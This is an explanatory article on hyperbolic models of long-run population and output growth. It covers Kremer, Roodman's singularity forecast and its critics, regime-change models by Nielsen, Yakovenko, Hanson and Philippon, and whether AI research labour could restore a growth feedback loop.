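Growth is hyperbolic when B is positive, which means when (1−α)(1−φ) is less than 1, or

φ > −α/(1−α)

When α = 2/3, the threshold for φ is −2, so growth can keep accelerating even as ideas become much harder to find. Suppose φ = −1. Each time technology doubles, the percentage improvement that one person produces falls to a quarter. But the doubling also allows eight times as many people to live, so technology's growth rate doubles. At φ = −2, the percentage improvement per person falls to an eighth, which exactly cancels the eightfold increase in population, and growth is exponential.

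The threshold depends heavily on how much production relies on a fixed input, such as land. In the simple model, land's share of output is 1−α, here one third. If the economy can also accumulate capital, land's share may be closer to a tenth, as Kremer supposes in one example, and the threshold drops to −9. Roodman gets the same figure from a model with several growing inputs.

| φ | B if land's share is one third | B if land's share is one tenth |
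|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −3 | −0.33 | 0.6 |

Values of φ above 1 would make technology accelerate even with a constant population. A φ of about 4 would reproduce the historical pattern with no contribution from population. Kremer uses modern data to rule this out, because a doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but there was no comparable rise in the twentieth.

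*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known measurements of φ. It defines research productivity as the growth rate per researcher, and finds that it has fallen sharply across industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips at the pace of Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has grown about three times as fast as productivity since 1930. If the number of researchers enters the equation as N does above, that ratio equals 1−φ. The paper estimates the ratio at 3.1, which makes φ about −2.1. Roodman's recalculation, which measures research by its inflation-adjusted cost, puts φ at −3.0.

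If land's share is one third, the threshold is −2, so −2.1 is almost at it and −3.0 is clearly below it. If the share is one tenth, both estimates are far above the threshold of −9. The evidence on research productivity therefore does not settle whether the old loop could have been explosive. It also comes from professional research in a rich country, and φ may have been different when farmers and smiths made most inventions. The estimate also changes if researchers duplicate one another's work. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reports that if doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 2^0.75, the figure for 1−φ falls from about 3 to about 2. B is then slightly positive, at about 0.08, even with a land share of one third.

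Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the research-productivity paper, questions why constant percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark affects whether ideas count as getting harder to find, because any φ between 0 and 1 makes them harder to find in percentage terms but no harder in absolute terms. The condition for hyperbolic growth is the same under either benchmark.

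Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. The earlier work measured research productivity as output growth divided by research effort, so anything else that slows the economy makes research look less productive. They examined the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth, using census records for US firms from 1977 to 2021 and counting patents as ideas. Patents per dollar of research spending rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by about 0.26% at the start of the period and 0.48% towards the end. Patents also remained linked to growth in sales per worker, while other influences on growth weakened. The results are correlations, and patents cover only some ideas, as the paper acknowledges. The ideas that matter most for growth could still be getting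 harder to find if they are ones nobody patents.

### How rising incomes broke the loop

The feedback continues only if extra output leads to extra people. Kremer's fuller model explains why this stopped. In this model, population takes time to adjust, and its growth rate depends on income. The rate rises with income while people are poor, reaches a maximum, and then falls as they become richer. Holding income at subsistence requires population to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. As technology accelerates, population can keep pace only if incomes rise a little, so they rise gradually. Eventually technology advances too fast for population to keep up, even at its maximum growth rate. Income per person then rises rapidly, and families have fewer children.

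On this account, the same acceleration that made population growth hyperbolic also ended it, without famine or a fixed ceiling. However, Kremer assumed that fertility falls at high incomes rather than deriving this from the loop. He cites several explanations, including longer schooling and higher wages, which make time spent raising children more costly. Fertility has clearly fallen. United Nations figures that Roodman quotes put average births per woman worldwide at 4.97 in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. A stable population needs slightly more than two. In the 2019 UN data that Jones uses, the figure was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

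Once population growth no longer responds to output, the research equation behaves differently. The growth rate of technology, g·N/A^(1−φ), can stay constant only if A^(1−φ) grows as fast as N. If population grows at a rate n and φ is below 1, technology therefore settles at

growth rate of technology = n/(1−φ)

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because ideas come from within the economy but their long-run pace depends on population growth, which is an input to the model. At n = 1%, technology grows by 1% a year if φ = 0 and by 0.33% if φ = −2. A larger population still has more ideas, but it no longer makes growth faster, so the model has no singularity.

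If population stops growing, n is zero and technology still increases without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero. With φ = −2, a growth rate that starts at 1% a year falls to 0.25% after a century of constant population. If population shrinks, knowledge approaches a ceiling while the number of people falls towards zero, which Jones calls the "Empty Planet" result. If income per person starts out growing by 1% a year and population falls by 1% a year, income per person ends up only 60% to 90% higher than today. Even at φ = 1, it ends up at about 2.7 times today's level.

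Roodman doubts that population growth explains the steadiness of modern growth. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no comparable slowdown. One reply is that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is that of every country doing research. Another is that the share of people doing research can rise for a while, which keeps growth above its long-run rate. The For Our Posterity blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an accounting exercise that attributes 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s to temporary changes like this. If that is right, population growth has so far contributed only a small part of modern growth, and the rest of that growth will not last.

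Steady growth is hard to explain in any model. In slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Jones shows that every standard theory produces it by assuming that something grows in exact proportion to its own size. In semi-endogenous growth, that something is population. But the population growth rate rose for most of history and has fallen since the 1960s.

### Whether AI could close the loop again

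Modern economies turn extra output into machines and schooling more readily than into people. Machines such as tractors raise output but don't invent anything, so the link from output back to invention is weak. AI systems that could do research would restore it. More output would buy more chips and electricity to run more AI researchers, and their ideas would raise output again. The number of AI researchers would not be limited, as a human population is, by how many children people want or how quickly those children grow up.

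The equations above indicate how strong this new loop would have to be to accelerate growth. Suppose first that AI does research but a constant number of people still do everything else. If a fixed share of output pays for the AI and each system costs a fixed amount to run, the number of researchers is proportional to A. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^φ, so growth accelerates only if φ is positive. With φ estimated near −2, AI would raise output without making growth explosive.

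If AI could do all work, in production as well as research, the number of AI systems would grow until an extra one produced only enough to cover its running costs. Those costs would limit the number of systems as subsistence limits population in Kremer's model, so the earlier condition, φ > −α/(1−α), would apply again. With a fixed input that accounts for a tenth of output, even φ = −3 would give hyperbolic growth. Cheaper computing would strengthen the feedback in both cases. Much therefore depends on how many kinds of work still need people, as well as on how good AI becomes at research.

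Some economists who study long-run growth take the possibility seriously. In an abstract quoted in For Our Posterity, Jones lists the longer-term prospect of AI augmenting or replacing human researchers among the forces that could offset slower population growth. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause if output rises far above its present trend, but neither claim is a forecast of infinite output.

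The case against concerns the step from ideas to output. As Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* puts it, if lower gains per researcher are holding back growth, the remedy is to add more and better researchers, which AI could supply. But if the patent evidence is right, research has remained productive and something else is slowing growth. More researchers, human or artificial, might then produce many more ideas without much more growth. Fort and colleagues do not identify the obstacle. One possibility they raise is that firms now benefit less from ideas developed by other firms, which would weaken the part of the loop that nonrivalry is supposed to strengthen.

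## Does the history of world output point to a singularity?

World output has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. Roodman fitted an equation to 12,000 years of estimates, and it projects infinite output in about 2047. That date is less reliable than the close fit suggests. Most of the growth in output before 1820 was population growth, and the early population figures are poor. Since about 1980 output has grown more slowly than the equation predicts, and a single speed-up around the industrial revolution would explain the record about as well.

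World output is measured as gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman argues that GWP is a better indicator than population of a society's capacity to innovate. GWP growth has also held up better than population growth, at about 3.5% a year in the 2010s.

### Estimating output before 1800

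No government measured national output in the ancient or medieval world, so historians multiply estimates of population and income per person. Angus Maddison put bare subsistence at $400 a year in 1990 prices. Roodman applies that income to the 4 million people thought to be alive in 10,000 BC, which gives a world product of $1.6 billion. Maddison has separate income estimates for AD 1 ($467), AD 1000 ($453) and a series of dates from 1500 onwards. For the years between these dates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population.

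On these figures, income per person rose by only 78% between 10,000 BC and 1820, while population rose 260-fold. Fitting a hyperbola to output over that period therefore largely repeats fitting one to population, and the early population figures again come from McEvedy and Jones. Output adds much information beyond population only after 1820. From then to 2019, income per person rose nearly 14-fold and population about sevenfold.

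The interpolation can also get the direction of change wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the same land. In Roodman's series, income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

Brad De Long had earlier extended the output series back to one million BC. According to Hanson (2000), he found a linear relation between world population growth and income per person in data from roughly 1850 to 1950, with each extra percentage point of population growth associated with about $1,165 more income. He then applied this relation to Kremer's population growth rates for earlier periods. Roodman objects that the relation comes from a century in which incomes were escaping subsistence, so it may not hold for the millennia in which they were stuck near it. De Long's results also fit poorly with the early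 figures Maddison later published, which fall slightly between AD 1 and 1000, while De Long's rise from $404 to $494. And because De Long calculated income from population growth, his income figures cannot serve as independent evidence that the economy accelerated.

De Long also multiplied the growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for gains in the quality and variety of goods that ordinary price indices don't capture, which steepens the end of the curve. Roodman omits this adjustment because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

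Roodman takes his margins of error from a database built for climate modelling, which allows ±1% for 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. He gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. Guinnane (2023) calls econometric results that rest on McEvedy and Jones unreliable, partly because they rounded their figures. Their errors are therefore not purely random, as standard statistical methods assume errors to be. This weakens the argument that errors in the data can only work against Kremer's model. McEvedy and Jones themselves implied that they had occasionally guessed.

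### A singularity in 2005

Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, fitted Maddison's output figures for AD 1 to 1973 with the curve

G = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − t)²

where G is world output in billions of 1990 dollars. It has an R² of 0.9986, meaning that it accounts for 99.86% of the variance in the figures. The singular date, 23 July 2005, passed without incident. Korotayev was writing after it and did not offer it as a forecast. His claim is that output followed the curve until the 1970s.

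The square comes from his model of the economy. Each person produces a subsistence minimum plus a surplus, and the surplus per person grows in proportion to population, so the total surplus is proportional to the square of population. If population follows a hyperbola, the surplus follows the square of a hyperbola, and output gets closer to that curve as the surplus becomes a larger share of it. In the growth equation, a squared hyperbola corresponds to a feedback exponent B of ½.

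Despite its high R², the curve fits the first 1,500 years badly. It gives about $4 billion for AD 1 and $68 billion for 1500, whereas Roodman's series, built on a later edition of Maddison's figures, has $78 billion and $274 billion. As in Kremer's regression, the early errors hardly affect R², since the $74 billion error for AD 1 is tiny beside the 1973 output of $16,000 billion. The curve fits the decades after the Second World War closely. By 1973, the last year of the post-war boom, it implied growth of 6.1% a year, but output grew by about 3.3% a year over the next 32 years.

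### Adding chance to the equation

Roodman set out to fit the growth equation in a way that allows for accidents. His version is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is the familiar feedback of output on its own growth. The constant δ, which turns out to be slightly negative, represents depreciation, such as the loss of knowledge or equipment. The last term adds a random push (dW) at every instant, and σ sets its strength. Roodman chose the term's exact form because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that this choice could misstate how much chance there has been in economic history.

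He added a random term for several reasons. It lets shocks compound over time, which Kremer's regression did not. The equation also handles observations at uneven intervals, which matters because the first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine years apart. He also hoped that randomness would soften the paradox of infinite output by making a singularity possible instead of certain.

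His preferred fit uses 35 observations from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one per decade after 1950. He suspects that the short-lived booms and slumps in annual figures bias the feedback exponent, B, downwards. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Since 2^0.55 is 1.46, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, and ten doublings make it about 45 times as high.

Simulated histories that start from the economy of 10,000 BC vary widely. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BC in one of them and is still finite in AD 5000 in others. The median date for infinite output is 1527. Simulations that start from the actual output of 2019, $73.6 trillion, vary much less, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite in these simulations is about 10^−69, so allowing for chance does not remove the prediction of infinite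 output.

The date moves when Roodman changes the data, but it stays within this century. With annual figures after 1950, it is 2073. With a series going back to one million BC, it is 2041 using figures for each decade and 2060 using annual ones. Raising or lowering all the early estimates by their margins of error moves the date by only three or four years.

The last years of the record have a larger effect on the estimated date. When Roodman stops the series in 2000, the median date for the singularity is 2031, which was then 31 years away. Extending the series to 2019 moves the median to 2047, still 28 years away. Johansen and Sornette's date for a population singularity moved later in the same way.

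### Where the model misses

Roodman tested which periods broke with the past by refitting the model at each date using only earlier observations, simulating growth up to that date and finding the percentile of actual output among the simulations. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, in no particular order. But output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, and all four percentiles since 1990 are low. A formal test on the preferred fit also rejects the assumption that one period's error is independent of the next.

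The table shows how these errors arise by comparing actual growth in Roodman's series with s·Y^B, the growth rate his estimates imply for the level of output at the start of each period. Both columns use continuous compounding, and depreciation is too small to matter.

| Period | Actual growth (% a year) | Growth implied by the model (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
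| 1500–1700 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The model's growth is too fast before 1700, mostly too slow from then until about 1980, and too fast since. A smooth curve fitted to a step up in growth would produce errors in this order. The most recent error matters most for the forecast. At the output of 2019, the model implies growth of about 7% a year, but the economy grew by 2.9% that year. The simple formula for the time remaining, 1/(B × growth rate), gives 52 years when B is 0.55 and growth is 3.5%, the average for the 2010s. That would put the singularity in about 2071, but only if growth started to accelerate again immediately.

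The model does worse with income per person. Roodman fitted it to France, which stands in for countries at the technological frontier, and found that the median simulated history becomes infinite before 6600 BC. An equation with a single feedback exponent does not fit the long stagnation and sudden rise of incomes, or their steady growth in the United States since then.

### What the tiny probability leaves out

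A probability of 10^−69 is weaker evidence for a singularity than it looks, because the fitted equation, with B above zero, allows output only to become infinite or to decay towards nothing in the long run. Depreciation outweighs growth only when world output is below about $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of its present level. So 10^−69 is the probability that random shocks will shrink the economy about a millionfold before it explodes. Growth of 3% a year for ever is not a possible outcome, so the model cannot be used to estimate its probability.

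The calculation also assumes that the equation has the right form. Roodman notes that his simulations include the randomness of history and the uncertainty in the estimated constants, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the true equation permits steady growth would have to allow up to a 1% chance of no singularity, which is 10^67 times the published figure. The pattern of errors above suggests that doubt about the equation should be much larger than 1%.

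When fitted to the longer series with annual modern data, the model gives a 98% probability that growth starting from the few people alive one million years BC never takes off. Either humanity was very lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, which Roodman thinks is more realistic. He suggests that constants estimated for people who have language may not apply to ancestors who had none.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047. He treats the result as an outside view, a forecast from the broad historical pattern that ignores the details of the present. He contrasts it with the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population stops growing and poorer countries catch up. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than growth theory assumes, and that it could accelerate greatly or collapse.

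### The case for a single transition

The most detailed criticism, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), came a few months later and found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating since the start of farming. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth, with no earlier trend, fits the record at least as well as long-run acceleration does.

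As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier, so they are not independent observations. When he regressed population growth on population using only data up to 1700, the range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, so the apparent strength of the trend comes from the industrial era. Data from that era can't be used to tell whether the acceleration was old or new, because both accounts predict that growth would accelerate then.

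Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data, which use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from a period as a proxy for its population. These series tend to show separate bursts of growth in different regions, which the researchers who compiled them link to the start of intensive agriculture. He considers this weak evidence against a smooth acceleration, and gives about a one-in-three chance that the data cannot distinguish between the two accounts at all.

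The rest of the argument comes from economic history. Most of the prominent economic historians he has read describe the industrial revolution as a break with the past. It began in Britain, while China, which was about as advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, made little technical progress at the time. Before the industrial revolution, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much each person could use until coal removed that limit. Modern countries also show that obstacles unrelated to size can hold back growth and later disappear. North Korea's economy may have grown at only a tenth of South Korea's rate for much of its history.

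The comparison between Britain and China is a problem for anyone who explains growth by the number of inventors in each country. It is less of a problem for a hyperbola fitted to world output, which doesn't predict where breakthroughs will occur. The energy objection is more serious, because if a physical limit held growth down until the nineteenth century, one equation with fixed constants cannot describe growth both before and after that.

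### The replies

In the discussion below the post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, when any value above zero produces a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. His regression doesn't settle it, because the range from −0.2 to 0.5 narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55 but includes many smaller positive values.

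Roodman's other complaint was that Garfinkel never specified what would count as a good fit. Any curve can fit any data if the errors can follow any pattern, so a fair comparison needs an explicit model of the errors for each account. Garfinkel accepted this too, but doubted that better statistics could make up for such poor data. Roodman's own tests firmly reject exponential growth at one constant rate throughout history, but he did not test Garfinkel's alternative, in which the rate changed once.

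Paul Christiano offered a simple calculation in favour of early acceleration. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after. He conceded that this conclusion is sensitive to the assumed population growth. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same reasoning gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

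The case for acceleration between the start of farming and 1500 depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of world population in AD 1. Roodman's series has 168 million people in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500. If the AD 1 figure were 30% higher, the population would only have doubled by 1500. With the 300 million that Johansen and Sornette use, growth would have been slower after AD 1 than before it.

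Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but he still favoured continuous acceleration over separate eras of growth. A model with separate eras has more constants, so it should fit the data better even if it is false. He added that the belief in distinct agricultural and industrial revolutions rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population data. Since 1500, the period with the best evidence, the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of jumping from one steady rate to another.

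Garfinkel replied that a transition could easily take a few hundred years, and that the early part of this one was partly due to an accident, the arrival of American potatoes and maize in Europe and Asia. He regards the two accounts as at least equally plausible. That seems right for the period before 1700. But the evidence since 1980 favours a transition that has ended, or at least paused, because output has grown at a fairly steady 3% to 4% a year, whereas growth on the hyperbola would have reached 6% or 7% by the end.

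In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes argued that output figures might not show acceleration even if it was happening. Each invention raises output by a limited amount, and its effect on the total depends on the size of the industry that uses it. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would have barely changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Advances in farming and manufacturing today also have a small effect, because both are now small parts of rich economies.

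Holden Karnofsky's essays had relied on the pattern of accelerating growth. He concluded in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that past data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with that pattern.

Growth could still speed up even if it does not follow a hyperbola. Roodman points out that giving even a small probability to his model greatly raises the odds of extreme outcomes. Garfinkel notes that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and then with industry, a forecaster might reasonably give more than an even chance to at least one further jump, although two cases are little evidence of when it would happen. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* says that such a sequence would imply slower growth than the hyperbola predicts for as long as the present era lasts, and then possibly a new era of much faster growth.

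## How is a change of growth regime modelled?

A growth regime is a period that one growth equation with fixed constants can describe. It ends at a turning point, when the constants change or a different equation is needed. A hyperbola drawn on linear axes can easily be mistaken for a change of regime, because it seems to turn sharply upwards at some date even though its constants never change.

### The knee that moves

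Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, gives a worked example in which population, in billions, is

S = 1/(7.061 − 0.003398·t)

where t is the year AD. The curve becomes infinite in 2078. Its doubling time falls smoothly, from 540 years in AD 1000 to 490 in 1100 and 40 in 2000, so no date separates slow growth from fast.

The apparent knee depends on how the plot is drawn. Suppose the plot is square, with a vertical axis that runs from zero to the last value on the curve, and call the knee the point where the line climbs at 45 degrees. For any hyperbola with a feedback exponent B of 1,

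years from knee to singularity = √(width of plot in years × years from its right-hand edge to the singularity)

Applied to Nielsen's curve, this gives:

| Years plotted | Apparent knee |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 2000 | about 1110 |
| AD 0 to 1500 | 1147 |
| AD 0 to 2000 | 1683 |
| AD 1800 to 2000 | 1953 |

Every row plots the same equation. Leaving the top half of the AD 0 to 2000 plot blank moves its knee from 1683 to 1799, close to the usual date of the industrial revolution.

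The fitted constants change at a real turning point. The straight line on a plot of 1/S against time bends, and the points on a plot of growth rate against population move from one line to another, regardless of how wide the plots are.

By this standard, *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) finds three hyperbolas separated by transitions lasting centuries. In the table, k is the growth rate per billion people, and the singularity dates follow from the fitted constants.

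| Period | k (% a year per billion people) | Growth rate, start to end (% a year) | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 500 BC | 2.21 | 0.010 to 0.252 | 103 BC |
| AD 500 to 1200 | 0.345 | 0.066 to 0.123 | 2013 |
| AD 1400 to 1950 | 0.448 | 0.157 to 1.142 | 2037 |

Population stopped following the earliest of these curves about 400 years before the curve would have become infinite. A singular date therefore applies only to its own growth regime, and a forecast based on it assumes that the regime will last. Nielsen sees no turning point at the industrial revolution. He attributes the slightly faster growth after 1400 to recovery from a series of catastrophes that included the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

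### A switch in 1693 and a peak in 2030

The physicist Victor Yakovenko disagrees about the industrial revolution. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes population N with the equation

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The growth rate is then 1/T + N/C, which is the straight line of Kremer's regression with an intercept added. While N is small, growth is close to exponential at the rate 1/T. Once N is much larger than C/T, growth is close to hyperbolic. The solution is

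N = (C/T) / (e^((t_s − t)/T) − 1)

with t_s the singular date. No single set of constants fits the whole record, so Yakovenko uses two, and the curves cross in 1693 at 0.58 billion people.

| | Before 1693 | After 1693 |
|---|---|---|
| T (years) | 2,800 | 593 |
| C (billion people × years) | 1,090 | 263 |
| Growth rate at the crossing (% a year) | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Singular date | 3130 | 2030 |

The coefficient of N², which is 1/C, rises about fourfold. Had the earlier curve continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people.

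The abstract gives the early value of T as 2,080 years, but the text gives 2,800, so the abstract apparently has two digits swapped. The other constants agree with 2,800, since multiplying it by the fitted C/T of 0.39 billion gives the C in the table. With T = 2,800, the curve also gives 3.6 million people in 10,000 BC, near the 4.5 million in the data, while T = 2,080 gives only 0.7 million.

The exact date is less certain. Two curves that cross always do so in a particular year, even if the real change took centuries. Yakovenko's early curve implies growth of 0.08% a year in 1500, while Kremer's figures show about 0.25% over the following period. If Kremer's figures are right, growth had sped up well before 1693. Nielsen and Yakovenko also use different population series, which differ most over the centuries just before the supposed break.

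Yakovenko attributes the 1693 break in growth to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. But the carbon record hardly supports this explanation. At that rate, eighteenth-century population growth would have added only about 7 parts per million, while natural levels before 1700 had ranged from roughly 250 to 285. Garfinkel also notes, in the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that coal mattered little to growth before the nineteenth century.

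Yakovenko's other change of regime replaces the singularity with a peak. He bends the straight line of 1/N away from zero with a formula that physicists use for energy levels that approach each other without meeting:

1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ²) / C

Far from t_s, this is the old hyperbola. At t_s, N reaches a maximum of C/τ. (The version he fits to the data starts from the full curve above, but is almost identical near the peak.) With τ = 32 years, the maximum is 8.23 billion people in 2030.

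The world had roughly 8.3 billion people in November 2026, slightly more than the supposed maximum. The margin is small, and Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are a little lower than the United Nations ones, so the pace of growth is a better test. Between November 2022 and November 2026, his curve rises by 0.16 billion, from 8.03 to 8.19 billion, while the actual population grew by about 0.3 billion. Population could still peak around 2030, but growth would have to stop much more abruptly than the formula allows.

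The predicted decline has even less support. The formula is symmetrical about its peak in 2030, so it gives the same population for 2062 as for 1998, 5.82 billion. It uses no data on a falling world population. Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed smoothing the yearly increase instead of the total, which produces a plateau. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase would then have to peak on the singular date, 2030, and it actually peaked decades earlier.

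### Hunting, farming and industry

Acceleration can also be modelled by combining exponentials. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats world output over two million years as a series of growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time. The simplest version adds the modes together. A fast mode that starts very small has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the slower ones and comes to determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

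A plain sum fixes how abruptly one mode replaces another. To let this vary, Hanson also joins the modes with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which economists normally use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y the new one, and a sets the speed of the changeover. If a = 1, the function is the sum. If a is very large, it is simply whichever of x and y is larger, so the switch is instantaneous. Differentiating shows what happens in between:

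growth rate = (1 − w)·(growth rate of x) + w·(growth rate of y), with w = y^a/(x^a + y^a)

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 along an S-curve, and a smaller a makes the rise slower.

The table gives the fits in Hanson's draft of May 2000. A mode's date is when it became, or will become, the largest.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Date, sum | Doubling time, CES | Date, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
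| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The sum needs an extra mode, which Hanson finds hard to interpret, to cover the slow start of industrialisation. The CES version makes the changeover gradual, so it doesn't need this mode. Its value of a is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry. With these values, w takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% for farming and about 430 years for industry. But the industrial changeover lasts 68 doubling times of the new mode, compared with fewer than three for farming.

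The modes are better read as a description than as a mechanism. If industry had been doubling every 15 years since 4700 BC, it would have started at about 10^−132 of its size in 1903, far less than one person's output. Hanson suggests a mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. In the same discussion as Garfinkel, Roodman objects that he has seen no simple equation of motion that produces growth in separate episodes.

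The CES model also fits recent data poorly. It implies that world output grew by about 5.4% a year in the 2010s, with the growth rate rising towards 11%. Roodman's series shows growth of 3.5% a year. Adding De Long's allowance for better goods, which Hanson's figures include, raises that only to about 4.2%, and growth was not rising.

### From two transitions to a third

Hanson's best-known conclusion is a forecast of how fast output would grow in the next mode. In the CES fit, farming doubled output about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Hanson also estimates that the hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast as the maximum size of animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years. If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these factors, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The final version of the paper concludes that history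 "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

The three factors are close together, but one is based on brain size rather than economic output, which leaves only two economic transitions. If the factor's logarithm varies normally, a standard 95% prediction interval from those two puts the next doubling time anywhere from less than an hour and a half to seven years, which would mean no speed-up. Adding the brain figure narrows the range to between about half a week and seven weeks, so most of the apparent precision comes from the least comparable case.

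The regularity also depends on the CES fit. In the plain sum, the passage from farming to industry takes two steps, which raise the pace of growth by factors of about 15 and 4, and the forecasts for the next doubling time range from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. By 2000 the estimate had fallen to days, although the record of world output had barely changed.

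The date of the next growth mode is also uncertain. If industry multiplied output as much as earlier economic modes did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

Roodman points out that the argument, if repeated, leads back to a singularity. If each mode lasts eight doublings and the next is 150 times as fast, a mode that doubles output every two weeks would last 16 weeks, and its successor 18 hours. Infinitely many modes would then fit into about four months. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and expects growth to reach physical limits within decades.

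Hanson's model and the smooth hyperbolic curve are more alike than they seem. In the CES fit, output doubled about 8.9 times in the hunting era before the growth rate doubled 7.9 times, and 7.6 times in the farming era before the growth rate doubled another 7.2 times. Dividing the doublings of the growth rate by the doublings of output that preceded them gives average feedback exponents of about 0.89 and 0.95. In Hanson's model, the growth rate rises in steps around a hyperbolic trend and, unlike in the smooth curve, is predicted to stay constant until the next step.

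### Productivity that grows in a straight line

Growth may not even stay constant between steps. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, studies total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually assume that TFP grows by a constant percentage. Philippon finds that it grows by a constant amount:

A(t+1) = A(t) + b

If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since, so the growth rate fell from 2.45% in 1947 to about 0.9% in 2019. Growth by a constant amount each year corresponds to B = −1 in the growth equation.

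The increments in productivity change size only occasionally. Philippon places the breaks at around 1650 and 1830 in Britain and around 1930 in the United States. The table measures productivity in units of each country's level in 1890.

| Period | Country | Yearly increment | Growth rate, start to end (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35 to 0.2 |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.82 to 0.5 |
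| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7 to 1.0 |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3 to 0.7 |

Philippon links the breaks to technologies used across the economy, such as electricity. The growth rate falls between breaks, but each break raises it again, so an average over several centuries can still look exponential or even hyperbolic. Garfinkel had mentioned a similar account, in which growth slows within each era until a breakthrough.

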